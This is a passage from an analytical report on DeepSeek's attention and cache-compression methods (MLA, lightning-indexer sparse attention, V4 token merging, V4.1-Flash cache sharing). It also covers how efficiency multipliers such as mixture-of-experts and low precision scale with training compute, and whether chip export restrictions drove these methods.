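For example, suppose *c* is (3, 1) and the matrix turns a pair (*x*, *y*) into the key (*x*, *y*, *x* + *y*, *x* − *y*). The key is then (3, 1, 4, 2), and its dot product with the query (1, 2, 0, 1) is 7. Applying the transposed matrix to the query gives (2, 1), whose dot product with (3, 1) is also 7. So the chip can transform one query instead of decompressing thousands of keys. *TransMLA* (2025) calls this step "absorb", because software can merge the key matrix into the one that produces the queries. For the values, averaging the latent vectors and then decompressing the average gives the same result as decompressing first, so software can merge the value matrix into the one that produces the layer's output.

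Word order complicates this. Most current models encode position by rotating each query and key through an angle proportional to the token's place in the text, so that their dot product depends on the distance between the two tokens. In MLA, that rotation would fall between the query and the matrix *W*ᴷ. It would vary with distance, so no single merged matrix could include it. DeepSeek therefore gives each token a separate key of 64 numbers for position, which all the heads share. Each query has a matching part, and the score is the sum of the two dot products. The cache holds 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token in each layer. At 2 bytes per number, that comes to 70,272 bytes per token over 61 layers, about a 57th of what multi-head attention would need and less than a seventh of Llama's figure.

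DeepSeek's 2024 paper on V2 reports that the model's cache was 93.3% smaller than that of DeepSeek 67B, its first large model. MLA accounts for most of this reduction. DeepSeek 67B, which used grouped-query attention, needed about 389 kilobytes of cache per token. V2 would have needed about 69 kilobytes in BF16, or 82% less. The rest of the reduction came from storing each number in about 6 bits instead of 16.

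MLA saves memory but requires more arithmetic. For each earlier token, a head multiplies 576 pairs of numbers for the score and 512 for the average, or 1,088 in all, compared with 256 in ordinary attention with heads of V3's size. But all 128 heads use the same cached vector, so the chip performs about 240 operations for each byte it fetches instead of one. An H800 can perform about 300 in the time it takes to fetch a byte. *AMLA* (2025) describes this as a shift from a workload limited by memory to one limited by arithmetic. *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025) modelled both designs on a range of hardware and found that the shift helps most on chips with slow memory.

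The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes MLA's quality as comparable to that of full multi-head attention. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that V2's version performs better than multi-head attention, while grouped-query and multi-query attention perform worse. Even comparable quality would make MLA an unusually good tradeoff, since other ways of shrinking the cache usually reduce quality somewhat.

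### Sparse attention in DeepSeek-V3.2

MLA shrinks each cached entry, but the model still uses all of them for every new token. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a model that selects the earlier tokens most likely to matter, then runs full attention only on those.

A small component called the lightning indexer makes the selection. It has its own short queries and keys, and it scores each earlier token *s* for the current token *t*:

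*I*(*t*, *s*) = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ(*t*) · ReLU(*q*ⱼ(*t*) · *k*(*s*))

The sum runs over the indexer's heads. Each head has a weight *w* that depends on the current token. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, so if two heads have weights 0.7 and 0.3 and dot products 4 and −2, the score is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8. The model keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and ignores the rest in that layer.

For a text of *L* tokens, this reduces the work of the main attention from the order of *L*² to the order of 2,048 × *L*. At 131,072 tokens, the longest context V3.2 handled in this training, the number of comparisons per layer falls from about 8.6 billion to 266 million, or 32 times fewer. The last token in that context is compared with 64 times fewer tokens than before. In a 4,096-token context, the last token is still compared with half as many tokens as before, and below 2,048 tokens the selection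 saves nothing. A chatbot that answers short questions therefore gains little from sparse attention.

The indexer still has to score everything in the context. *ADIndex* (2026) explains that the indexer's work grows with *L*² over the whole prefill and with *L* for each token in decode. It takes little compute per entry because it has few heads, uses short vectors and calculates in FP8. In the later V4-Pro, which uses the same kind of indexer, scoring an entry takes about a sixteenth as many multiplications as running the main attention on it. At that ratio, an indexer that scores every token would do as much arithmetic as the main attention does on 2,048 tokens once the context reached about 33,000 tokens. *IndexCache* (2026) identifies the indexer as a significant part of attention's compute at long context lengths, and DeepSeek's next models reduced the indexer's compute.

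DeepSeek added the indexer to a finished model, V3.1-Terminus. It first trained only the indexer, for 1,000 steps on 2.1 billion tokens, to imitate the distribution of weights in the full attention. It then switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens, about 6% as many as V3's main training stage used. A developer can therefore adopt sparse attention without training a new model from scratch, though the conversion is still a large training run.

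The experimental version of V3.2 performed about as well as V3.1-Terminus on DeepSeek's benchmarks, and the two scored similarly in a public ranking based on user votes in November 2025. Outside testers found it slightly better at long texts, and it led by four points on one test of long-context reasoning. The extra 944 billion training tokens may have contributed to those gains, but the results make a large hidden loss of quality unlikely.

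Selecting tokens does not shrink the cache, since any earlier token might be among the 2,048 selected for a later one. V3.2 therefore does less arithmetic but has just as much data to load, which worsens the imbalance that Wu and colleagues describe. On contexts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens with 429 new ones, V3 loads about 5 to 6 gigabytes of cache for every 10¹⁵ operations, and V3.2 loads 13 to 36. Both ranges are below the 39 to 60 gigabytes for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which uses grouped-query attention. Still, once sparse attention had reduced the arithmetic, storage and data transfer were the obvious things to reduce next.

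### Merging tokens in DeepSeek-V4

MLA stores one short vector per token. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* also reduce the number of vectors by merging those of neighbouring tokens into one. After the first two layers, the models alternate between two kinds of attention.

Compressed sparse attention keeps one entry for every four tokens. Each entry is a weighted average of eight tokens, four from its own block and four from the block before, so neighbouring entries overlap. The model calculates the weights from the tokens, using a separate set for each of the 512 numbers in the vector. An indexer then selects the most relevant entries, 512 in the smaller V4-Flash and 1,024 in the larger V4-Pro.

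Heavily compressed attention keeps one entry for every 128 tokens, which leaves so few that the model reads them all instead of selecting some. In a context of a million tokens, a heavily compressed layer holds about 7,800 entries, while a layer of the first kind holds 250,000 and, in V4-Pro, reads about a thousand of them. The first kind gives the model access to particular passages, and heavily compressed attention gives it a coarse view of the whole text.

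Merging loses fine detail. A token also cannot use the merged entry for its own block, because that entry would contain information about later tokens. Every layer therefore also keeps the last 128 tokens uncompressed. This sliding window uses the same amount of runtime memory however long the text is.

DeepSeek reports savings at a context of one million tokens, compared with V3.2:

| | Arithmetic per new token | KV cache | Active parameters |
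|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro | 27% of V3.2's | 10% of V3.2's | 49 billion |
| V4-Flash | 10% of V3.2's | 7% of V3.2's | 13 billion |

V4-Pro uses a third more parameters per token than V3.2 but needs only about a quarter of the arithmetic, because attention accounts for most of the computation at that length. DeepSeek says the cache is about 2% of the size it would be with a typical grouped-query design in BF16. Part of that reduction comes from low precision, as the models store most of each entry in FP8 and run the indexer in FP4.

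The merging's effect on quality is harder to determine. V4-Flash's base model beat V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks with far fewer active parameters, and V4-Pro outscored Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with million-token contexts, so a strong model can use heavily compressed attention. But V4 also had new training data, a different optimiser and other architectural changes, so these results don't show whether the same model would have been better without the compression.

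### Sharing the cache in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash in September 2026 with a focus on agents, whose work is mostly reading. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes three main changes: a prefill that needs less compute, layers that share a cache, and 4-bit storage.

DeepSeek divides the model's 40 layers into a 20-layer encoder and a 20-layer decoder. In an ordinary transformer, each layer calculates its cache entries from the output of the layer below, so the input must pass through every layer before the model can generate any output. V4.1-Flash calculates all of the decoder's long-range entries from the encoder's final output. Prefill can therefore stop at the encoder for all but the last 128 input tokens, which continue through the decoder to fill its sliding windows. As a result, the model activates 8 billion parameters per input token and 16 billion per output token, and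 prefill takes about half as much arithmetic as before. DeepSeek adapted the idea from YOCO, a 2024 design in which the upper half of a model reuses the cache of the lower half.

Second, most layers no longer keep their own long-range cache. The encoder's first two layers have only a sliding window. Its other 18 layers form three groups of six, and in each group the first layer creates entries and selects the relevant tokens, then the other five reuse both. The decoder's 20 layers all share one set of entries, though every fourth layer makes a new selection from them. As a result, 38 layers use only four sets of entries. This let DeepSeek merge fewer tokens, two per entry in the encoder and none in the decoder, whereas V4 merged 4 or 128.

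The third change extends FP4 from the indexer to the main cache. There, 4-bit numbers take up less space and load faster, but they don't save any arithmetic, because the chip converts them to a longer format before using them. The sliding windows stay in FP8 because they proved sensitive to rounding.

The size of the cache follows from these settings. Three sets of entries at half an entry per token and one at a full entry make 2.5 entries per token. Each entry has 512 numbers of 4 bits, which take 256 bytes, and 32 bytes of scaling factors. The indexer's key adds 128 numbers in 64 bytes, with 4 bytes of scaling factors:

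2.5 × (256 + 32 + 64 + 4) = 890 bytes per token

If each of the 38 layers kept its own entries, the total would be nearly 12 times as large. The 890-byte figure is about a quarter of V4-Flash's and 1/437 of the first DeepSeek model's.

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 67B | 389 KB | 389 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 70 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3.5 KB | about 3.5 GB |
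| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 bytes | 0.9 GB |

The two older models could not handle a million tokens, so their figures in the last column are only for scale. The figures for V4-Flash and V4.1-Flash leave out the sliding windows, which add little to the total for a long text. On disk, however, copies of the windows took up almost half of V4's stored cache, because its servers saved one at the end of each input and each output, and agents' sessions have many short rounds. V4.1-Flash's servers keep the windows in ordinary memory for a few minutes and then discard them. If an agent returns later, the server rebuilds the windows by running the last 128 tokens through the model again. The rebuilt windows are approximate, because an exact reconstruction would need 128 tokens for every layer. With this shortcut, the cache on disk is about an eighth the size of V4-Flash's.

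The amount of arithmetic in decoding also hardly depends on context length any more. DeepSeek calculates that when the context grows 256-fold, from about 4,000 to about a million tokens, the work for each new token rises by only a quarter. This count gives less weight to low-precision operations. Only four layers still score the whole context. The first of these in the decoder also selects up to 16,384 promising positions, and later indexers search only those.

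Speculative decoding can also produce more than one token per pass through the full model. A small model drafts several tokens and the full model checks them together, without changing output quality. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method generates text 60–85% faster for each user of V4-Flash than DeepSeek's previous method at the same total throughput. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) also found DSpark's method faster than V3-style drafting on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips.

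DeepSeek describes the loss of quality from 4-bit storage as marginal and that from the approximate windows as negligible, and it calls the encoder-decoder design comparable to the baseline, but it gives no scores to support these judgements. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports tests of one part of the design, in which only some of V3.2's layers select tokens and the others reuse their selections. When one layer in eight made its own selection, scores on three long-context benchmarks fell by less than a point. At one in 32, the score on LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long documents, fell by 29.8 points, though additional training reduced the loss to 5.2. In V4.1-Flash, 8 of the 38 layers make their own selection, about one in five, which is well above the one in eight that caused little loss in V3.2. But the tests did not cover shared cache entries, where V4.1-Flash saves the most.

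Compression may hurt performance on long documents. V4.1-Flash has almost twice as many parameters as V4-Flash and newer training data, and its base model scores 5.8 points higher on MMLU-Pro and 9.9 points higher on HumanEval, a coding test. On LongBench v2, which tests long documents, it scores only half a point higher and remains 6.3 points behind V4-Pro. A loss from compression would be most likely to appear on such a test, but the models differ in too many ways to show that the smaller cache is the cause.

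## Does a method save more when more compute is used?

Amodei's example of a method that halves the cost of training at every budget assumes that the compute multiplier is constant. If the multiplier grows with the size of the training run, labs with more hardware benefit proportionally more, and if it shrinks, labs with less hardware do. Researchers have measured how the multiplier changes with scale for mixture-of-experts and several older methods, but only on models far smaller than those leading labs train. They know less about low precision and compressed attention.

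### How a multiplier affects two unequal labs

Suppose one lab trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, another uses 10²⁶, and both adopt a method with a constant multiplier of 3. The ratio of their effective compute stays at ten to one, but the difference triples from 9 × 10²⁵ to 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

What this does for the models depends on how their loss falls as compute rises. In experiments, the loss *L* usually follows a power law:

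*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* / *C*ᵃ

*E* is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, *A* / *C*ᵃ, is the reducible loss. A method with multiplier *m* has the same effect as multiplying compute by *m*, so it divides the reducible loss by *m*ᵃ. This factor does not depend on *C*, so both labs cut their reducible loss by the same fraction.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured an exponent *a* of 0.093 for small Transformers. At that value, a multiplier of 3 cuts reducible loss by 9.7%. If the smaller lab's reducible loss was 0.500, the larger lab's was 0.404, and the method lowers them to 0.451 and 0.364. The larger lab's lead in loss shrinks from 0.096 to 0.087, while its lead in effective compute triples. With a constant multiplier, which lab gains more therefore depends on whether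 the gain is measured in loss or in effective compute.

A multiplier that changes with compute can be written as

*f*(*C*) = *k*(*C* / *C*₀)ᵇ

where *k* is the multiplier at a reference budget *C*₀, and *b* determines how fast it changes. Let *k* be 3, *C*₀ be 10²⁵ and *b* be 0.1. The smaller lab still gains a factor of 3, but the larger one gains 3 × 10⁰·¹, or about 3.8. Its reducible loss falls by 11.6% instead of 9.7%, and its advantage in effective compute grows from 10 to 12.6 times. This is slow growth, since the multiplier only doubles when compute rises a thousandfold. If *b* were −0.1, the larger lab would gain a factor of 2.4, and its advantage would fall to 7.9 times.

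The larger lab may also have found part of the improvement already. Suppose its engineers have an unpublished method with a multiplier of 2, and the published method does the same job with a multiplier of 3. Switching to the published method improves the larger lab's efficiency by a factor of 1.5, while the smaller lab's improves by a factor of 3. Publication then halves the larger lab's advantage, from 20 times to 10. If the two methods saved compute in unrelated ways, the larger lab could use both for a combined multiplier of 6, and its advantage would remain at 20 times.

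| | Smaller lab's effective compute afterwards | Larger lab's effective compute afterwards | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant multiplier of 3 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 10 | 10 |
| Multiplier that grows with compute (*b* = 0.1) | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 10 | 12.6 |
| Larger lab already has a 2x method for the same job | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 20 | 10 |

### Ten years of improvements, tested on small models

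Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They began with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

Most components made little difference. Normalising the numbers before each step of a layer instead of after it improved efficiency by a factor of 1.87. Replacing an older optimiser with AdamW improved it by a factor of 1.67, encoding word order by rotation by 1.44, and using a newer activation function by 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule changed the result by less than 5%.

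The team then trained models of many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, to see whether the gains grew with compute. It compared the modern Transformer with an older style of Transformer and with the LSTM, the leading design for language before 2017. The LSTM's reducible loss fell with compute at an exponent of 0.067, against 0.093 for the Transformer. A Transformer therefore needs compute proportional to *C* to the power 0.72 (0.067 / 0.093) to match an LSTM trained with compute *C*. The multiplier, which is the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's, grows as *C* to the power 0.28 and nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a high loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2017, its advantage was about 77 times.

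The two Transformers scaled at nearly the same rate, with exponents of 0.093 and 0.089, so Gundlach and colleagues classify the improvements between them as scale-invariant. This classification is approximate, because if the small difference in exponents were real and persisted, the newer design's advantage would grow by a factor of about 1.8 between 10¹⁶ and 10²² FLOP.

The other improvement that grew with compute was a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended using most of any additional compute for a larger model. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that model size and training data should instead grow in equal proportion. The old rule does little harm to small models, but it leaves large ones with far too little data. Using published formulas, Gundlach and colleagues estimated the gain from the new rule at 3.7 times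 at 2023 compute budgets.

At budgets of about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360 times over an LSTM. The move to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, the new division of the compute budget 3.7, and everything else about 2.6. Because these factors multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms, and the first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of the total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the whole period's improvements might amount to only about 20 times, less than the 32 times they attribute to better hardware over ten years. They conclude that developers with large budgets have gained much more from algorithms than those with small budgets.

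This conclusion depends on a very long extrapolation. Their largest Transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train (by the rule of six operations per parameter and token), tens of thousands of times less than the 2023 budgets. They also changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total then ranged from 485 to 35,860, but the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have scaled better, since few researchers have worked on scaling them.

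The study also provides little evidence about the methods in this debate. When the chip restrictions began, every major lab already used Transformers and the Chinchilla result was public. Of the main Chinese efficiency methods, the total includes only mixture-of-experts. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test it, because routing is hard to study in tiny models, and instead took a constant multiplier of 2 from earlier papers. That assumption accounts for most of the 2.6 for "everything else", and later measurements contradict it.

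Their results also show how much a multiplier depends on the baseline. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers becomes about 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't improve after an initial factor of 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers. A lab that already uses Transformers therefore gets no new advantage from the fact that they scale better than earlier designs.

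### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, asked a related question about export controls: could a country with a fixed supply of chips keep improving its models? They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at small and large scale, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only with more compute. They used published results to classify seven advances, then tested some of them on a small open-source version of OpenAI's GPT-2.

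They trained each version for 50,000 steps at two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and counted the steps each needed to match the basic model. Layer normalisation keeps the numbers in each layer within a standard range, and FlashAttention calculates ordinary attention while moving less data to and from the chip's slower memory. In multi-query attention, all heads share one key and one value.

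| | Classification | Multiplier at 50 million parameters | Multiplier at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

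The combined gain of up to 3.5 times fell by almost half when the model doubled in size, so these advances don't look independent of compute in the experiment. Sanderson and colleagues nevertheless emphasise the gain as evidence that chip controls cannot stop progress. The two attention methods did better in the larger model, as the theory predicts, but only went from harmful to roughly neutral. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the team estimates that full convergence would take about 600,000 steps, twelve times as many as they ran.

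One reported multiplier also conflicts with the study's definition. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the basic version in the same number of steps, 3.418 against 3.542. It must therefore have reached the basic version's loss in fewer steps, which would make its multiplier greater than 1 instead of the reported 0.96. If so, sparse attention improved more with scale than the table indicates.

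Sanderson and colleagues classify mixture-of-experts as compute-dependent, with a multiplier of 7 to 11, but their experiments didn't include it. The 7 comes from Google's Switch Transformer, which trained about seven times as fast as a dense model with the same operations per token. The 11 comes from dividing the chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B by those for DeepSeek-V3, so it also reflects every other difference between the two models. Their main argument for the classification is that routing has overheads that are worthwhile only in large models, and that all the experts need memory and fast connections. They name MLA and low-precision training among the reasons for V3's efficiency but don't classify either one.

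### Why multipliers do not always multiply

When a lab adopts several methods at once, the total gain can be smaller than the product of their published gains. Gundlach and colleagues found that four updates to the older Transformer gave a combined gain of 1.33x, although multiplying the gains from their individual tests predicts 3.55x. For the whole change from LSTM to modern Transformer, the measured gain was 7.9x, while multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7x.

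The way they ran the tests probably explains much of the discrepancy. They replaced parts of a finished modern design with older ones, which may work badly with the rest of the design, so removing a part can do more harm than its absence did in the original design. Sanderson and colleagues added parts to a basic model. The gains from their three compute-independent advances multiplied almost perfectly in the smaller model, with a measured total of 3.48 against an expected 3.65.

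The result of combining two methods also depends on whether they speed up the same part of the model. Suppose that attention and the expert layers each take half of a model's running time. Doubling the speed of either makes the whole model 1.33 times as fast, and multiplying two such gains gives 1.78. But if one method doubles the speed of attention and the other doubles the speed of the experts, the model runs twice as fast. If both methods double the speed of attention, attention takes a quarter of its original time while the experts take as long as before, so the model is only 1.6 times as fast.

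A lab with its own fast attention method gains less from DeepSeek's than the published figures suggest. A lab that has already cut the compute it uses for everything except attention gains more, because attention is a larger share of the compute it still uses.

### Mixture-of-experts saves more in larger training runs

The best evidence that a Chinese method's multiplier grows with compute comes from *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. The researchers trained more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters to compare mixture-of-experts with dense designs. They call the compute multiplier of a mixture-of-experts model over a dense one "efficiency leverage".

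The researchers chose a learning rate, batch size and balance between model size and data to suit each design, since settings that suit a dense model can put a sparse one at a disadvantage. With the computation per token held constant, loss fell whenever they activated a smaller share of the experts, down to the lowest share they tried, 0.8%. The size of each expert mattered less, and an intermediate size worked best. For any given design, the multiplier grew with the training budget.

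Their fitted coefficients imply that when a model activates 3.1% of its experts, the multiplier grows by a factor of 1.26 for every tenfold increase in compute. This means *b* is 0.1, as in the example above. With experts of the best size, their formula predicts a multiplier of just over 7 at 10²² FLOP.

The researchers tested the prediction by training two models on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model had 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active, and the dense one had 6.1 billion. Their final losses differed by less than 0.01, but the dense model needed about seven times as much computation. The sparse model's average benchmark score was slightly higher, at 45.5 against 44.0. It did much worse on one reasoning test, BBH, scoring 35.7 against 48.0, so similar loss did not mean similar ability at every task.

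If the formula held for much larger runs, the multiplier would be about 14.5 at 10²⁵ FLOP and 18 at 10²⁶. For DeepSeek-V3's settings and compute budget, the formula gives about 12, and Llama 3.1 405B used 11.5 times as much training compute as V3. The closeness of these numbers is only weak support for the formula, because mixture-of-experts accounts for only part of the difference between the two models. The runs behind the formula used at most 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/11,000 of V3's compute. Testing it directly at the frontier would require training a dense model with several times the compute of the sparse one, which no lab has a commercial reason to do.

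An influential 2022 study by Clark and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that the advantage of sparse models shrinks beyond a certain size. Tian and colleagues attribute this to Clark's team training every model on the same amount of data. In Tian's tests, the best sparse model for a given compute budget was smaller than the best dense one and trained on more data, so a fixed amount of data leaves sparse models undertrained. This explanation is plausible. If it is right, a lab that runs short of good training data could be closer to Clark's conditions, and its multiplier might grow more slowly or stop growing.

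Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites the Ant Group result as a reason to think that Gundlach and colleagues understate the importance of scale. It also cites an earlier study of models with many small experts, which estimated a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. At that budget, the Ant Group formula gives a multiplier of only about 4.6 for its 3.1% design. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the earlier study's sparser models and partly to its use of the same training settings at every size. Both studies found that the multiplier grows with compute, though their estimates of its size differ.

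### Sparser models and the hardware they need

Moonshot ran a similar experiment before building its Kimi K2 model. *Kimi K2* (2025) defines sparsity as the total number of experts divided by the number each token uses. In training runs of around 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP, Moonshot kept eight experts active and varied the total. To reach a validation loss of 1.5, a model with a sparsity of 48 needed 1.15 times less compute than one with a sparsity of 32, 1.39 times less than one with 16, and 1.69 times less than one with 8.

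Each doubling of sparsity therefore gave a multiplier of about 1.2, and the gain did not fade within that range. But each doubling also roughly doubled the memory the experts occupied. Even if the multiplier of any particular design is constant, labs with plenty of chips can also benefit by choosing a sparser design, because they have enough memory for the experts and enough users to keep them busy.

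Moonshot tested a sparsity of 64 but chose 48 for K2 because sparser models make the infrastructure more complex. It raised sparsity to 56 in its later K3 model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 16 of 896 experts, according to the Kimi website. Moonshot reports that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but this figure also includes the effects of new attention methods, training techniques and data.

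Other studies confirm that sparsity lowers loss for a given number of operations. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found this at each of five training budgets, and the best models also had more total parameters as sparsity rose. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) fitted a formula that explained 99% of the variation among the models used to fit it, but only 68% among models with 98% sparsity, which were held back as a test. Predictions for designs sparser than those tested are therefore less reliable than the close fit suggests. The same study found signs that sparse models gain more than dense ones from writing out longer reasoning, but the evidence comes from a single sparse model.

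These formulas count operations, but a lab pays for time on chips. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) explains why the two can diverge. As the number of experts grows, routing takes longer, chips fetch more weights and exchange more messages, and the matrix multiplications become too small to use the hardware well. Once each expert receives too few tokens per step, reducing operations no longer shortens the run. In Moonshot's tests, going from a sparsity of 32 to 48 reduced operations by a factor of 1.15. That saving would disappear if each operation took 15% longer in the sparser model.

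For mixture-of-experts, the multiplier measured in operations grows with compute in tests of up to about 10²¹ FLOP. K2's training run used about 3,000 times as much compute as Moonshot's largest tests, and no comparable measurement exists at the scale of the leading labs' runs. The saving in chip time probably grows more slowly than the saving in operations.

### Low precision depends on the chip and the loss gap

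Gundlach's and Sanderson's multipliers count operations, so they leave out most of what low precision and FlashAttention save. Sanderson and colleagues found that FlashAttention barely reduced the number of steps, but it cut training time from 106 minutes to 83 for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 for the larger one. The speedup therefore grew from about 1.3 to 1.5 times, even though the saving in operations was close to zero for both models.

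For low precision, a sensible multiplier is the speedup in chip time divided by the factor by which training must increase to make up for rounding errors. The speedup depends mainly on the chip and on the share of time spent multiplying matrices. Two labs with the same chips and software and similarly shaped models should therefore see much the same speedup, whether they have a thousand chips or a hundred thousand. The share of time spent multiplying matrices varies somewhat with size, because larger matrices use the hardware better and larger clusters can spend more time on communication.

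Offsetting the effect of rounding could take more compute at larger scale, even if the percentage gap in loss stayed the same. Suppose the gap between FP8 and BF16 is 0.25%, the upper limit in DeepSeek's tests, and a model has a total loss of 2.0, of which 1.6 is irreducible. The gap is then 0.005, or 1.25% of the reducible loss, and with Gundlach's exponent of 0.093 it would take about 14% more compute to close. With ten times the compute, the total loss falls to 1.92. The same 0.25% gap is then about 1.5% of the reducible loss and would take about 17% more compute to close. If FP8 makes training 1.5 times as fast, the net multiplier falls from about 1.31 to 1.28.

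This shrinkage is slight, and the assumption behind it may be wrong. DeepSeek's gap was small enough to be noise, so the true penalty for using FP8 may be close to zero at every model size. The published gaps for 4-bit training come from different recipes, model sizes and training lengths, so they don't form a trend.

Low precision probably has a nearly constant multiplier for labs with the same chips. The multiplier may shrink in very long runs, since the gap between Nvidia's 4-bit training and its higher-precision baseline widened towards the end of one. Nobody outside the leading labs can tell what happens at frontier scale, because neither DeepSeek nor Nvidia trained its largest model in full at both low and higher precision.

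### Attention saves more with longer texts

The savings from compressed attention depend mostly on how much text a model processes, and sparse attention saves little on short texts. A small company that runs long coding sessions can therefore save a larger share of its costs with sparse attention than a large company that answers short questions.

MLA shrinks the cache by the same factor at any context length. But the cache makes up a larger share of the total cost in long contexts, so MLA's effect on that total also grows with length. A lab's training budget affects both savings only indirectly, because labs with more hardware can train models for longer contexts and run them for more users.

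Separately, the effect on a model's quality could depend on training compute. Sanderson and colleagues found hints that sparse attention does less harm in larger models. They also cite research finding that, at a context length of about 32,000 tokens, making attention denser improved results more efficiently than making the model bigger and its attention sparser. If that holds generally, the best degree of sparsity varies with context length, and a multiplier measured on one kind of text may not apply to another.

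Moonshot's tests for K2 are a rare comparison of attention designs across several compute budgets. Each layer of DeepSeek-V3 has about twice as many attention heads as the model has layers. Moonshot trained some models with that ratio and others with half as many heads, using between 1.2 × 10²⁰ and 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Doubling the number of heads lowered the validation loss by 0.5–1.2%. But for a model of K2's size with a context of 128,000 tokens, using 128 heads instead of 64 would have raised inference compute by 83%. Moonshot chose 64 and relied on sparser experts to keep quality high.

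K2 still uses MLA, and this experiment changed only the number of heads, so it does not show how MLA's effect on quality changes with scale. In DeepSeek's comparisons, MLA was at least comparable to full attention, which suggests a training multiplier near 1 and a large saving in running the model. No public measurements show whether that remains true at the leading labs' compute budgets. The same applies to sparse attention and V4's token merging. DeepSeek tested both in finished models but did not publish a series of otherwise identical models at increasing compute budgets.

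None of these measurements covers reinforcement learning. Forethought argues that the technique is probably more effective in larger models, because a model has to succeed some of the time before training can reinforce its successes. It also notes that no study has measured how the multiplier changes with compute. An experiment would have to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of earlier training, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure the general skills that make reinforcement learning valuable.

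## Which methods came from scarcity, and which still help on better hardware?

The value of an efficiency method on better hardware depends partly on the problem it solves. Every lab can use a method that makes any large model cheaper, but a way around slow connections between chips is worth little to a lab with fast connections. Most of the methods in this debate are the first kind, and two of the main ones, mixture-of-experts and FP8, are older than the chip restrictions.

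### Where the methods came from

Mixture-of-experts has the longest history. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) cites a 1991 paper on the idea by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton. Google researchers introduced the sparse version for very large networks in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017). The layers had up to thousands of experts, but each input used only a handful. DeepSeek's small experts, shared expert and bias method refine this design.

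Nvidia, Arm and Intel published the FP8 formats in September 2022, a few weeks before the first broad export rule. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) gives faster training and inference as the main motive. *FP8-LM* (2023) used the formats to train language models more than a year before DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek cites it as an inspiration.

The fixes DeepSeek had to add had little to do with export rules. It corrected for imprecise addition, a flaw in Nvidia's whole Hopper generation, including the unrestricted H100. Its fine-grained scaling factors resemble the "microscaling" formats that other researchers proposed in 2023, and Nvidia had already announced that its Blackwell chips would support those formats when DeepSeek published the V3 report.

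DeepSeek invented multi-head latent attention (MLA) and introduced it in 2024, after the restrictions began, so scarcity could have prompted it. But the reason given in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* applies to every lab. Models' memory needs grow by more than 1,000% a year, while the capacity of high-speed memory grows by less than 50%. Also, the export version of the chip had slower connections but no less memory.

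The encoder-decoder split in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came partly from an American company. Sun, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Tsinghua University in Beijing described the original design, YOCO, in *You Only Cache Once* (2024). *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives the cost of serving agents as the reason for adopting the split and doesn't mention export rules.

### The case that scarcity mattered

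Scarcity may still explain why Chinese labs took these ideas as far as they did. Brendan Burke, a semiconductor analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Fortune that Chinese labs found a more efficient form of attention because they had less compute, whereas American labs at first just used more compute on an inefficient one (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*).

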